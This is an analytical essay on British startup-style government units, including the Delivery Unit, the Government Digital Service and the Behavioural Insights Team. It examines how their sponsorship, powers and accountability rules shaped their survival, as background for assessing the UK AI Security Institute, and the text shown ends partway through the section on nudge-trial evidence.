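# British startup-style government units and the prospects of the UK AI Security Institute

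## What a startup inside government is

A startup-style unit is a small team inside the British government that has a political sponsor, outside specialists and some freedom from the normal rules on hiring, pay or spending. Prime ministers have set up their own units for decades. *The Art of Delivery* (Clement, 2022) lists Edward Heath's Central Policy Review Staff, Harold Wilson's Policy Unit and Margaret Thatcher's Efficiency Unit. Since 2010 ministers have used such units mostly for specialist work, such as rebuilding government websites, running behavioural experiments, buying vaccines and writing AI tools for officials. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, is another such unit, and its leaders call it a startup inside government. Most of the older units no longer exist in their original form,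 so their histories are relevant to how long the institute might last.

### The working parts

The fullest official description of such a unit comes from *Move fast. Fix things*, a speech Darren Jones gave in January 2026 as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister. He announced taskforces for the prime minister's priorities, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. He wanted the same thing in "peace time". Each taskforce would have its own ministerial sponsor and a direct line to No 10, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury. It could hire quickly from within the civil service, bring in outsiders on short appointments, buy things faster and spend more before needing approval. Its narrow mission would be to clear obstacles to delivery, leaving policy questions to others.

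Every exemption on that list depends on the sponsor, because each is a favour from someone senior. The academic paper *Digital government units* (2019) compares six government technology teams in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. It reports that officials in the British team feared closure if the government lost the next election, or even if a reshuffle moved their minister.

Outside recruits join for the mission and the promise of less paperwork. Some join only temporarily, such as the No 10 Innovation Fellows, technologists whom the government places in departments for "tours of duty" of 6 to 18 months. In the round that Jones described, 0.7% of applicants to become fellows succeeded.

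Jones left out early results that the public can see, which the units themselves have usually treated as essential. According to *Digital government units*, such teams tend to pick easy targets first to justify their money and powers. The article warns that the early pace may not last once a team reaches old computer systems and entrenched habits. Its evidence on motives is thin (five interviews, all with officials of the British team), but the warning matters for judging any young unit, because a good first two years may reflect the choice of targets more than the unit's ability.

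### The rules that such units try to escape

Each British government department has two people at the top who answer to Parliament. The secretary of state answers for everything the department does. The Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability* explains that this duty exists by convention, not law, and obliges ministers to explain what happened, put things right and sometimes resign. The permanent secretary, the senior official, usually answers separately for the money as "accounting officer". HM Treasury's *Public spending* (2021) makes that official personally responsible for the propriety, regularity, value for money and feasibility of the department's spending. An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails those tests can ask the minister for a formal direction, which the department normally publishes.

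This arrangement makes a semi-independent unit awkward for the officials and ministers around it. If the unit sits inside a department, the permanent secretary is personally responsible for spending by people who were hired to ignore the department's usual practices. If it sits at the centre and works on another department's services, the secretary of state may have to defend a failure that someone else designed. *Digital government units* fairly points out that ministers may resist such units because of this accountability, and not just out of jealousy.

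The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition, with exceptions that include some temporary posts. In practice, hiring is more burdensome than that principle suggests. Pat McFadden (2024), in *Reform of the state has to deliver for the people*, a speech he gave as the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, said that applications could take days to fill in and that good outsiders struggled with the jargon of "behaviours" and "success profiles". He proposed asking applicants for programming jobs to show that they could program.

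Pay is probably the harder limit for a unit that competes with technology companies for staff. Departments set most salaries within annual guidance from the centre of government, and the highest salaries need separate approval. But departments can pay a "Pivotal Role Allowance" to senior people they can't easily replace. The Institute for Government's *20 ways to improve the civil service* (2024) proposed loosening the eligibility rules for that allowance to keep more specialists.

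The Treasury also limits what each department can spend on its own authority. A department needs Treasury consent to spend above its limits, and to spend any amount on something "novel, contentious, or repercussive", where "repercussive" means that it could create costs or precedents elsewhere. A startup-style unit exists to do novel things, so it tends to need this consent even for small sums. Departments add their own approvals. Jones described a plan to modernise technology at the tax authority, HMRC, that faced 40 separate approval processes. A pilot scheme cut them to two and saved two to three months.

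HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a letter sent to accounting officers in April, has since loosened the ordinary rules by giving most departments higher limits and more of the responsibility. An exemption from slow approvals is therefore worth less to a unit than it was ten years ago, though novel spending still needs consent.

Whatever exemptions a unit has, it is still subject to the spending review, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets to 2028-29 and capital budgets to 2029-30. Reviews now take place every two years, as the National Audit Office's *HM Treasury overview 2024-25* (2025) records, so the next is due in 2027. Some departments will then face real-terms cuts, according to PoliticsHome's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face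 Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026). A unit inside a department depends on that department's budget, and when the department has to find savings, a small unit without a strong sponsor is easy to cut.

### Legal forms, and who can close each

How easily a government can end a unit depends a good deal on what the unit is in law.

| Form | What it is | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Team or directorate | Part of a department, with no legal identity of its own | The department's ministers and senior officials, or the prime minister through a reorganisation |
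| Executive agency | A distinct part of a department with its own chief executive and accounts | Ministers, normally without a new law |
| Statutory body | An organisation that an Act of Parliament creates | Parliament, or ministers using powers that an Act gives them |
| Company | A separate legal person under company law, which the state may own wholly or in part | Its owners, who can sell it or wind it up |

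Startup-style units nearly always begin as teams or directorates because a minister can create one in weeks, though the next minister can close it just as quickly. The prime minister can also reorganise whole departments, usually without legislation, through what is known as a machinery-of-government change.

A statute makes a public body slower to abolish but doesn't make it safe. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a research funder, has this protection. NHS England, which ran the health service in England, had it too, under an Act of 2012. In 2025 Keir Starmer still announced its abolition, in a speech on reform of the state that the Institute for Government largely welcomed, though ministers needed legislation to carry it out.

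### An early example: the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit

Tony Blair set up the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit in June 2001, after a first term in which he felt public services had improved too slowly. Its head, Michael Barber, had run a similar team for schools. *Civil Service Reform in the Real World* (Panchamia and Thomas, 2014) gives the most detailed account. Barber had about 40 people from the civil service, local government and consultancies, many of whom he picked himself, and £2 million for consultants. The unit tracked 17 priority targets in four departments, covering health, education, transport and crime.

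The unit's staff gave each target a traffic-light rating for its prospects, and a department could change the rating only by producing evidence. Every two or three months Blair chaired a "stocktake" on each area with the secretary of state and the permanent secretary, and Barber opened with a short presentation on what was going wrong. When a target was off track, a joint team spent about six weeks finding out why. Although the unit could not cut budgets, it had influence because Blair gave it his time, sometimes half a day a week, and ministers did not want to look bad in front of him.

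Clement reports that by 2005 departments had met key targets on emergency waiting times, GP appointments and rail punctuality, but had missed those on literacy, numeracy and road congestion. It is hard to say how much of this the unit caused. Adrian Brown, who worked there, credits its focus with real reductions in waiting lists, but he also told Dunton (2024), in *Special delivery*, that government spending was rising at historic rates and that departments could game some of the measures.

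The unit weakened well before it was abolished. From 2003 the Iraq war and pressure to resign took up more of Blair's attention, and staff sometimes struggled to get departments to act when they no longer had a stocktake coming up. Barber left in 2005 and other able people followed. In 2007, under Gordon Brown, the unit formally became part of the Treasury and took on 30 cross-departmental priorities, with 153 measures under them. Ministers now answered to cabinet committees and rarely to the prime minister in person.

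The coalition government said it scrapped the Delivery Unit in 2010. But Dunton writes that the Treasury kept the unit's talent while No 10 set up a very small implementation unit, which moved to the Cabinet Office two years later and grew. Panchamia and Thomas found that this successor used many of the same people and tools, and they describe the original as abolished "in name". In 2021 Boris Johnson announced that he was bringing the Delivery Unit back.

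### Where the startup language comes from

The startup comparison came in with the technologists, and nobody had applied it to Barber's unit. *Digital government units* quotes an official of the Government Digital Service, the central team for online services, who said in 2012 that working there was "like a startup". McFadden made the comparison a slogan for the whole state in a speech at University College London on 9 December 2024. He said government could "think a little bit more like a start-up", which was milder than the Cabinet Office's advance announcement, *Pat McFadden vows to make the state "more like a start up"*.

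McFadden mainly meant a way of working in which teams start small, test on real users, fix what fails and repeat. His best example was Universal Credit, the benefit that replaced several older ones. Its first phase cost hundreds of millions of pounds and achieved little. The government then moved the work out of the department to a mixed team of about 30 people, who began with a few claimants in Sutton and improved the service as they went. McFadden offered £100 million for similar "test-and-learn" teams, starting with temporary accommodation and family support in four areas. Public Digital (2024), a consultancy set up by founders of the Government Digital Service, welcomed the speech for putting the consultancy's own ideas at the centre of public service reform, but added that acting on them would be harder than giving a speech.

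In his 2024 speech, McFadden promised simpler hiring across the civil service, but no special freedoms for favoured teams. Jones promised those thirteen months later, when McFadden had already left the post. By July 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. A unit built on the 2024 speech would have needed a new sponsor twice in under two years.

The usual objection predates the speech. Andrews, Thornton and colleagues wrote in *Making a success of digital government*, a 2016 Institute for Government report, that "Government is not a start-up" and was "liable to inch forward rather than leap". They made the remark in passing and didn't develop it into an argument, and their report favours digital reform and small-scale testing. But the report also notes that governments have competing objectives and several lines of accountability, which new technology doesn't remove, and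 these points could support such an argument.

This clash surfaced in the US in 2017, when an inspector general found that 18F, a government technology team, had not followed its parent agency's security rules. A co-founder of 18F replied that the finding was about compliance and had nothing to do with actual security. That may be true, but a public body, unlike a private startup, mostly can't decide which of its procedures are pointless. Jones conceded another difference between startups and government when he said he would not let a local hospital go broke. Customers and investors decide whether a startup survives. The nearest equivalents for a government unit are its sponsor and the Treasury, and either can withdraw support for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the unit's work.

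### Four outcomes

A unit continues to exist separately if it keeps its own leader, budget and name. In an absorption, a larger body takes the unit in and it loses all three. A unit's authority declines when it still formally exists but loses its powers or its sponsor's attention, as the Delivery Unit did after 2003. A spin-out moves the unit and its staff to a company or charity outside government. These outcomes can follow one another, and a unit in decline is an obvious candidate for absorption.

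Whether a unit still exists is a poor measure of its success. Panchamia and Thomas studied four civil service reforms that people inside government regarded as relatively successful, and counted them as successes because useful changes outlived the teams and leaders behind them. They conclude that most reforms have a shelf life. By that test, a unit has done well if its methods and staff spread through its host department, even if its name disappears, but not if it keeps its name and does little.

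The test can be too generous, though. The Delivery Unit's tools survived after 2010, but the targets they had served did not, and one official told Panchamia and Thomas about facing less scrutiny from the centre than ever before. The things to check in an absorbed unit are whether its work continues, whether its specialists stay, and whether anyone senior still has to act on their findings.

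## The Government Digital Service: central powers and their loss

In the summer of 2010 Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur, wrote a report on the government's online services for Francis Maude, the Cabinet Office minister in the new coalition. *Directgov 2010 and beyond: revolution not evolution*, named after the main public website of the time, recommended that public services become "digital by default". The Cabinet Office later told Parliament that the government created the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 to carry this out. Mike Bracken became its first director, and Maude was its sponsor for the next four years.

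Tom Loosemore, who helped Lane Fox write the report and was deputy director of GDS until 2015, described those years to MPs in November 2018. His account in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) is detailed but hardly neutral. He said that senior officials in the 1990s and 2000s had found technology "a bit scary" and handed it to large suppliers, at a cost of billions of pounds. By 2010 only one person at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) still knew what was in its systems, and that person was close to retirement. Britain was eighth in the United Nations ranking of online government.

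Labour politicians agreed that things had to change. Tom Watson, a former Labour minister in the Cabinet Office, wrote after leaving power that his party should have done what Maude was about to do. Loosemore recalled that people generally expected the opposition to continue the reforms if it won an election, though some GDS officials had been less confident of surviving one.

GDS wanted people who would otherwise have gone to Google or Facebook. Dafydd Vaughan, a software developer at GDS from 2011 to 2016, told the same hearing that before 2010 he would almost certainly have had to join an outsourcing company to build public services, which didn't interest him. GDS staff blogged about the problems they were working on and spoke at events, and Vaughan thought this openness brought in recruits by itself.

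### Four powers

GOV.UK, the single government website, was GDS's first public result. Before it, according to Loosemore, the government had 2,000 websites, and people had to know how departments were organised to find anything. GDS put the main information in one place and had specialists write it in plain language, because it believed that people who write good policy may write poor web pages. Its programmers released new software ten times a day, up from once every six months. Running the site gave GDS some control over what departments published, but Vaughan told MPs that departments' communications teams still managed some pages and published duplicates.

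GDS then wrote a standard for new online services, based on the one it had used for GOV.UK. The standard required teams to research what users needed, test prototypes, run a public trial and keep improving the service after launch. Some departments took "digital by default" as a reason to close other channels. Loosemore described "huge arguments" with departments that wanted to hide their phone numbers, and called it "indefensible" that one DWP service was available only online.

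Loosemore told the committee that government has thousands of standards and that what matters is who enforces them. GDS could enforce its own because it had spending controls, rules that require departments to get central approval before large purchases. The threshold for digital spending was £100,000. When a department asked for approval, GDS staff could challenge it to split a huge contract into smaller ones, use open standards, consider smaller suppliers and keep enough expertise to understand what it was buying. Loosemore called this "the most important lever that GDS had", though GDS said little about it in public.

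GDS deliberately applied the controls unevenly. In 2013 and 2014 the Home Office was keen to change, so GDS told the department's digital team to get on with the work and checked on it every three months. Departments that were attached to contracts worth £1 billion a year got much closer supervision. If a large supplier was the obstacle, Maude would call its chief executive into his office and say the game was over. Jeremy Heywood, the most senior civil servant, supported him.

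The fourth power was a programme of demonstrations. In 2012 GDS and the big delivery departments chose 25 "exemplar" services to redesign from end to end. GDS also demanded that every permanent secretary put a digital leader on the department's board. The permanent secretaries disliked this, but all eventually did it.

The best-known success was at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) in Swansea. At a panel discussion reported in *The rise and fall of GDS* (Ross, 2018), Bracken recalled colleagues warning him off the agency because "sticky tape" held its systems together. GDS and the agency's own team rebuilt its services while cutting its operating costs by 19% in two years. Bracken said they managed it because "nobody was looking", as Swansea was a long way away and a good permanent secretary left them alone.

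By March 2015 the public could use 20 of the 25 exemplars, 15 as live services and five as trials. But the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) shows that many of the changes were shallow. GDS's own 2015 review had financial data for 22 exemplars, of which only 12 had a positive net present value, meaning that their benefits exceeded their costs after discounting for time. In nearly two-thirds of the exemplars, a better website had not led the department to change the older system behind it or make it more efficient.

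GDS also worked on Universal Credit, the benefit programme that McFadden later used as his model for test-and-learn. Loosemore sat on the review that stopped the programme in 2013, after three years and about £450 million of spending. For a time ministers sat with the new team every week, heard its findings from research with claimants and changed the policy on the spot. Loosemore said the strain put him and others in hospital, and he regretted that relations with ministers had become so difficult. Many of his GDS team then moved to DWP and took their methods with them.

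### A bigger budget and a weaker position

Maude, Bracken and Loosemore all left in 2015. Loosemore told MPs that the GDS leadership had planned its own exit because the founders were disruptive by temperament and thought the next phase needed people who would support departments more and fight them less. Stephen Foreshew-Cain, who took over, promised departments' digital teams that GDS would back them if their superiors pushed them to do the wrong thing. He stayed about a year. Kevin Cunnington ran GDS for most of the following period and was still in charge when he gave evidence to the Science and Technology Committee in March 2019 (*Oral evidence*, 2019).

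GDS did not lose funding when its founders left. In the 2015 Spending Review the government agreed £455 million for GDS from April 2016 to March 2020. By October 2019 it employed over 800 people, more than some whole departments, according to Computer Weekly. The government had expected it to deliver savings of at least £3.5 billion. GDS also took on new duties. From 2016, for example, it planned to run an academy to train 3,000 civil servants a year in digital skills.

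Most of the new money was for "platforms", shared components such as GOV.UK Pay for payments and Notify for messages, which any department could add to its own services. The National Audit Office found that GDS had set aside 57% of its budget over four years to develop them. One payment system could replace hundreds, but it would save money only if departments gave up their own. The plan therefore depended on other departments' cooperation, soon after GDS had lost the minister who could demand it. In 2018 Loosemore said that many departments were "completely refusing" to use GOV.UK Pay.

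The auditors' findings on spending controls were mixed. GDS reported that the controls had reduced IT spending by £1.3 billion over the five years to April 2016, but this figure rests on a guess about what departments would otherwise have spent. In 2015-16, requests for up to £1 million took 47% of the time that staff spent on controls and produced 1% of the savings. GDS could have freed almost half of that time, and lost very little of the savings, by raising the threshold from £100,000 to £1 million, though some departments might then have split their contracts to stay under the new limit.

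Departments had reasonable complaints as well. GDS had scattered its guidance across manuals and blogs, and had removed some of it without fixing the links. Its standards were broad principles open to interpretation, so departments often couldn't predict how GDS would judge their work.

The controls also reduced the dominance of large suppliers less than GDS's founders had hoped. Large companies took 94% of spending in 2015-16, one percentage point less than in 2012-13, even though small and medium-sized firms won 64% of sales through G-Cloud, an online catalogue that made it easier for them to sell to government.

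The auditors advised GDS to define its role more clearly and to balance firm checks with more consultation. GDS had already begun to review each department's projects together, which reduced the number of separate approvals.

In April 2018 Matt Hancock, the culture secretary, won control of data policy from GDS. Loosemore attributed the move to Hancock's personal enthusiasm, and doubted that HMRC would worry about a message from the culture department. The government had also failed to appoint a chief data officer, a post that GDS's supporters wanted at the centre of government. Loosemore had concluded that the permanent secretaries vetoed it.

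### Verify and the 2019 verdict

GOV.UK Verify was a platform that was supposed to let people prove their identity once and then use that proof across government. Outside companies did the checking under contract, among them the state-owned Post Office. (Darren Jones, who was on the committee that questioned Loosemore, declared that he had acted for the Post Office on its contract, and added that he took no responsibility for the project's success.)

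In 2017 the National Audit Office was already worried that some people found Verify hard to use, that departments were adopting it more slowly than GDS had expected, and that GDS had backed away from making it compulsory. Nine of the 12 services that used Verify also kept their department's own login method, so for them Verify was an additional system. In 2019 the auditors found that Verify had missed its targets. Its expected benefits had fallen from £873 million to £217 million, according to ITPro's *Government 'must focus on replacing legacy IT systems'*.

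The departments held back, but they had good reason to be wary of a login system that some of their users couldn't get through. GDS began the identity work while Maude was its minister, so his departure can't explain the weaknesses in the system's design.

The Commons committee published its conclusions on the whole programme in *Digital Government* on 10 July 2019. The MPs found that GDS had "lost its way" and that its role was "increasingly unclear", according to Global Government Forum's *UK's digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs*. They dated the loss of momentum to Maude's departure and also blamed the exit of senior officials. UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government* read the report as thinly veiled criticism of Maude's successors and of Cunnington. Computer Weekly reported that the committee wanted the government to enforce minimum standards, which would have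 restored part of what GDS had done through its spending controls.

Coverage of the report also mentioned Britain's fall in the UN ranking, from first in 2016 to fourth in 2018. This is weak evidence of decline, because Britain can fall when other countries improve, and fourth was still well above the eighth place that Loosemore remembered from 2010. Some of the other countries were improving with British help, and the government's reply to the MPs cited its support for the United States, Australia and Canada. In October 2019 ministers also promised a "robust" set of measures of digital progress, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government promises digital progress metrics after critical report* (2019).

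In 2021 the government split GDS. A new Central Digital and Data Office took over strategy, standards and spending controls, while GDS kept GOV.UK and the other shared products. That September the two heads, Joanna Davinson of the new office and Tom Read of GDS, appeared as separate witnesses in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). The split gave both bodies a clearer job, as the auditors had wanted. But GDS could no longer stop a department from signing a bad contract, and the new office, which could, did not run the products that had made GDS's name.

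### Why GDS lost its authority

The MPs blamed the loss of political leadership, and Loosemore had told them much the same. He accepted that Brexit had understandably taken ministers' attention, but said that without political backing the centre had stopped challenging departments. Someone had told him that departments now treated the people who ran GDS's spending controls "just like birdwatchers", who turned up and could safely be ignored. He said he would bring the controls back "tomorrow" if he could.

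The dates don't entirely fit this account. In March 2017, nearly two years after Maude left, the National Audit Office still described the controls as strong. It complained that GDS was spending too much time on small sums and was too vague about its rules, so some of the later loosening may have been a sensible response to the audit. The remark about birdwatchers is a second-hand anecdote from someone who had left three years earlier.

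GDS had also fallen short while it still had its sponsor, as the exemplars and the figures for large suppliers show. At the 2018 hearing, Loosemore said that GDS no longer had the prime minister and the Cabinet Office behind it, and Jones answered that "it did not work when you had it". Loosemore replied that he was very proud of the progress. Seven years later, Jones nevertheless built his own taskforces around ministerial sponsors.

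Bracken put more of the blame on the departments and the Treasury. According to Ross, Bracken thought many heads of department saw shared platforms as a loss of power, and he called their "culture of sovereignty" phenomenal. He described the Treasury as "the single most toxic culture" GDS had dealt with. Loosemore said, more specifically, that the Treasury liked to approve large capital projects based on five- or ten-year business cases, many of which he considered fiction. Online services need a permanent team to keep improving them, which is a running cost, and GDS never persuaded the Treasury to fund them that way.

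Bracken's account explains why GDS had trouble, but not why its trouble grew. GDS had faced the same departments, Treasury and accountability rules in 2011, and had still closed hundreds of websites and forced its way into IT contracts. The Treasury also agreed to the £455 million. The trouble may have grown because the departments gained support at the centre. Loosemore said it was on the public record that the chief executive of the civil service wanted departments to keep their sovereignty, and that "the buck stops there". Resistance also varied widely between organisations. The Home Office and the DVLA cooperated, which suggests that the attitude of individual leaders mattered at least as much as the structure of government.

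A third explanation, from Kattel and Takala's *Dynamic capabilities in the public sector* (2021), is that GDS lost what made it different by turning its skills into a profession across the civil service. They argue that GDS had succeeded by bringing in new ways of working and a new idea of what counts as value in government. They treat it as an example of a "dynamic capability", an organisation's ability to question established routines, and conclude that such capabilities need regular renewal because organisations keep absorbing them into routine. They also published a journal article on the same case, *The case of the UK's Government Digital Service* (2023).

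Kattel (2022), in *Dynamic capabilities of the public sector*, connects this to the sociologist Max Weber, who contrasted authority based on exceptional leaders with authority based on rules. On this view, a "charismatic" organisation eventually becomes part of the ordinary, rule-bound bureaucracy. Kattel also discusses a finding by the political scientist Dan Breznitz and others that several countries' most inventive agencies began on the edge of government, where politicians were less likely to interfere. Bracken's story about Swansea fits this finding. But GDS was in the Cabinet Office and got its powers from being at the centre, so it was unlikely to go unnoticed.

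Kattel and Takala's study is a single case based on interviews with current and former GDS employees. The interviewees know how the work changed, but they are not well placed to judge whether departments had acquired the skills or only the vocabulary. From inside a central unit, success at spreading a method can also look like being sidelined. Telling the two apart would require evidence from the departments and, ideally, a comparison with a similar unit that kept its sponsor.

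Some independent evidence supports their argument. The National Audit Office found in 2017 that departments widely used the methods GDS had promoted, such as building software in short cycles. Loosemore thought that by 2018 no department should still need a chief digital officer on its board. But the skills seem to have spread mainly among mid-level officials. He described thousands of them who now had higher expectations, but just two permanent secretaries whose approach he admired. The Institute for Government had similarly written in 2016 that the next round of changes would go far beyond the remit of digital officers and require much more capable departmental leaders. So departments had gained people who could design a good service, but often lacked leaders who would let them replace the system behind it.

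The loss of Maude as its sponsor probably best explains GDS's decline, because it is the clearest change between the years when GDS could impose its will and the years when it couldn't. Maude had made it hard for departments to resist GDS, and this became much easier after he left. The spread of digital skills then gave departments a respectable argument for running their own affairs, and GDS's mistakes, above all Verify, gave them another. GDS's money and staff did not make up for that.

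Much of the evidence comes from the same few people, which is one reason for caution. Bracken and Loosemore ran GDS together and then both worked at Public Digital, which helps other governments set up similar units. They have an interest in the view that the model was sound and that others failed to support it. Kattel's 2022 paper is not wholly independent of their account, since he thanks Bracken for interviews. The National Audit Office, the main source with no stake in GDS's reputation, gives the most weight to GDS's own errors.

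### What lasted, and the position in 2026

GOV.UK is still the main entry point to government online. In January 2025 the government's *State of digital government review* said that countries around the world had copied it, and that digital teams too often succeeded "despite the system rather than because of it". In 2018 Bracken had said something similar about GDS's achievements.

GDS's working methods have also lasted. Kasoulide (2026), in *The Internal Administrative Law of Designing Digital Public Services*, treats the design cycle that GDS created as part of the internal law of government, the rules by which officials govern their own work. She argues that the cycle affects both the services the public gets and how the administration behaves. The profession that GDS helped to create has also grown, and the public sector now employs nearly 100,000 digital and data specialists.

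Governments including those of the United States, Singapore, Argentina and Australia set up digital units on the GDS model. Loosemore told MPs that setting one up was the first thing Public Digital did with nearly all of its clients. He and Bracken both singled out Argentina, where the digital team had the president's support and a ministry of modernisation that worked across departments. These copies are good evidence of GDS's early reputation but weaker evidence of its results, since many governments adopted the model before the full cost of Verify's failure was known.

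The problems GDS couldn't solve remain. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible in 2019, told MPs that government had finished the simplest parts of the work and that old systems were holding up the rest. *Digital government units* warns of this slowdown. In June 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) again listed old systems among the main barriers to reform. The public sector was spending over £26 billion a year on digital technology, but the committee found no clear plan for turning the government's vision into results. The government had published a roadmap without overall measures of progress, almost seven years after ministers promised a robust set of them. The committee also named hype as a barrier, giving the example of a supposed £45 billion a year in productivity savings.

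GDS had by then grown again, after reuniting with the Central Digital and Data Office in January 2025. But the committee's announcement of the report, *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector is...* (2026), described delivery as "hamstrung" by the disruption of GDS's move out of the Cabinet Office. The MPs called for an urgent review of its remit and a Cabinet-level minister to drive the work, as Maude had. They also wanted a head of GDS more senior than Bracken had been, with the rank of permanent secretary, who would also be the government's chief digital officer.

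The government had been moving the other way. Davinson, who had returned as interim chief digital officer to oversee the enlarged GDS, left in September 2025 when a nine-month contract ended. Ministers had said they would recruit a permanent successor, but in December they scrapped the post and gave most of its duties to a permanent secretary who already ran a department, as Trendall (2025) reported in *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role*. Since Burnham's reorganisation in July 2026, GDS has belonged to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

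When the government replied to the committee in October 2026, it did not engage with the recommendation for a chief digital officer. It also said it couldn't publish annual figures for departments' spending on digital transformation because its financial systems didn't allow it. In the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the reorganisation had only added to concerns about who was responsible for the work. Ministers promised an action plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce dedicated to old systems.

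## The Behavioural Insights Team: from Cabinet Office unit to charity-owned company

While GDS was gaining powers over departments, the Cabinet Office had another startup-style unit without such powers. David Cameron's government set up the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) in July 2010, with seven staff, to apply research on decision-making to public policy. The team was inspired by *Nudge*, a 2008 book in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that governments can change behaviour by presenting choices differently, without bans or large changes to financial incentives. According to Prospect's *Inside the nudge unit*, Cameron's adviser Steve Hilton noticed the book and later helped to found the team. Newspapers called it the "nudge unit".

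Its director, David Halpern, knew Whitehall better than the founders of GDS did. He had been chief analyst in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit from 2001 to 2007, and he came to the team on secondment from the Institute for Government (Bowie, 2023). The Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2010–11* (2011) describes regular meetings with Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy, who took a strong interest in the work. Gus O'Donnell, then the most senior civil servant, chaired a quarterly steering board that agreed the team's priorities. The first were public health, consumer policy and energy efficiency, and the board later added crime, fraud and unpaid debt.

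### A closing date and a savings target

The government gave the team two years, until July 2012, to transform two major areas of policy, spread understanding of behavioural science across government and save at least ten times what it cost. If it failed, it would close. According to an account on the website of Nesta, the charity that later bought the team, the team was applying one of its own ideas to itself. People tend to accept whatever happens if they do nothing, so the team made closure the default.

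A review in the summer of 2012 found that the team had met all three objectives. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Annual update 2011-2012* (2012) put the savings at about 22 times the team's cost, and forecast that specific measures would save at least £300 million over the next five years. The objectives were easier to meet than they sound, because nobody had defined "transform". The account on Nesta's website puts the return at more than 100 times the cost, but says that the team hadn't completely transformed whole areas of policy.

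The team also had mixed success in spreading understanding. In its first year it gave seminars to senior officials from 18 departments. But Research Live's *Behavioural Insight Team yet to win converts, finds NAO* reported an early finding by the National Audit Office that departments weren't consulting the team about alternatives when assessing new regulations.

The team's better claim to survival was its use of randomised controlled trials. In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a letter, message or service, and one group usually gets the existing version. If the groups are large enough, chance is unlikely to explain a big difference in results, so the new version probably caused it. The government already sent millions of letters, so such trials were cheap to run. In July 2012 the team published *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a guide to running these trials.

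The Cabinet Office paper *Applying behavioural insights* (2012) describes a trial that shows why this was useful. In November 2011 HMRC sent one of four letters to each of about 3,000 doctors who had missing tax returns. A generic letter got a response from 4% of its recipients, and the traditional letter from HMRC's campaign aimed at doctors got 21%. A simplified version, with the required action at the top, got 35%. The fourth letter added one of the team's favourite techniques, telling people what most of their peers do. It said that 97% of doctors had filed all their returns. The team expected this to help, but the response rate was again 35%.

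### The tax letters

The team's best-known trials tested that same technique on people who were late paying income tax. In the first, HMRC wrote to 140,000 taxpayers. The response rate was 67.5% for its old-style letter and 83% for a letter saying that most people in the recipient's town had already paid. The team and its ministers quoted this difference of about 15 percentage points for years. However, the old and new letters differed in other ways, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the message about neighbours.

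*Applying behavioural insights* acknowledged this and reported smaller gains from trials that isolated the message. In a trial with 1,400 late payers, a message about local people raised the payment rate from 38.7% to 45.5%. In a much larger trial, the best message raised it from 36.8% to 40.7%. *The BIT's tax experiment is on NBER* (2014), a blog post by an academic in the field, called the 15-point claim "eyebrow-raising" because earlier studies of such messages had found an average effect of roughly zero.

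*The Behavioralist As Tax Collector* (Hallsworth, List and colleagues, 2017) provides the fullest published evidence, though it is not an outside evaluation because Michael Hallsworth worked for the team. The trial covered 101,471 people in England, Wales and Northern Ireland who had missed the payment deadline of 31 July 2011 and owed between £400 and £100,000. HMRC randomly divided them into six groups. One got the standard reminder, and the other five got the same reminder with a short message added after the first sentence.

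| Message added to the reminder | Increase in the payment rate after 23 days |
|---|---|
| Nine out of ten people pay on time | 1.3 percentage points |
| Nine out of ten people in the UK pay on time | 2.1 points |
| The UK message, plus a statement that the reader is in the small minority who have not paid | 5.1 points |
| Paying tax means everyone gains from public services | 1.6 points |
| Not paying tax means everyone loses out on public services | 1.6 points |

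The researchers stopped the main count at 23 days because a second reminder could arrive after that. Together, the five messages raised payment by 2.2 percentage points and brought forward about £4.9 million. After 70 days, only the message about being in a minority still had a statistically significant effect. A second experiment, on 119,527 people in 2012, confirmed that this message worked. In other experiments, described by Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues in *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, messages about the tax authority's monitoring and enforcement had the most influence on compliance.

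These are good results for one or two extra sentences, but most of the money was tax that HMRC would probably have collected later anyway, and official claims obscured this. In 2011 the team wrote that a national version of the first trial would bring in £160 million about six weeks earlier and free staff to collect £30 million a year from other work. By September 2012 the UK government's *Government's nudge unit goes global* credited the letters themselves with £30 million of extra revenue a year.

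### How large the effects usually are

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) check such claims more widely in *RCTs to Scale*. They collected every trial run since 2015 by two American nudge units, one in the federal government and the other BIT's North American office. After exclusions, they compared 126 trials covering 23 million people with nudge trials from academic journals. Nudges increased the share of people who did what the organisers wanted, such as getting a vaccination or paying a fine, by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

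Most of the gap came from which trials got published. In the journal trials covered by DellaVigna and Linos (2020), an earlier version of the study, the typical group that received a nudge had 484 people, enough to reliably detect only a large effect of about 6 points. The typical group in the nudge units' trials had about 10,000 people, enough to detect an effect of less than 1 point. If researchers and journals mostly publish statistically significant results, small studies will get published mainly when their effects look large, sometimes through luck. The 2022 version attributes about 70% of the gap to this, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves, such as more in-person contact in the journal studies.

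BIT's American office deserves some credit for the comparison, because it kept a record of every trial, including the failures, and handed it over. The average effect of its own trials was 1.7 points. Nudge practitioners were also realistic about what such trials achieve. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect for the nudge units, the median guess was 4 points, but among practitioners it was just under 2.

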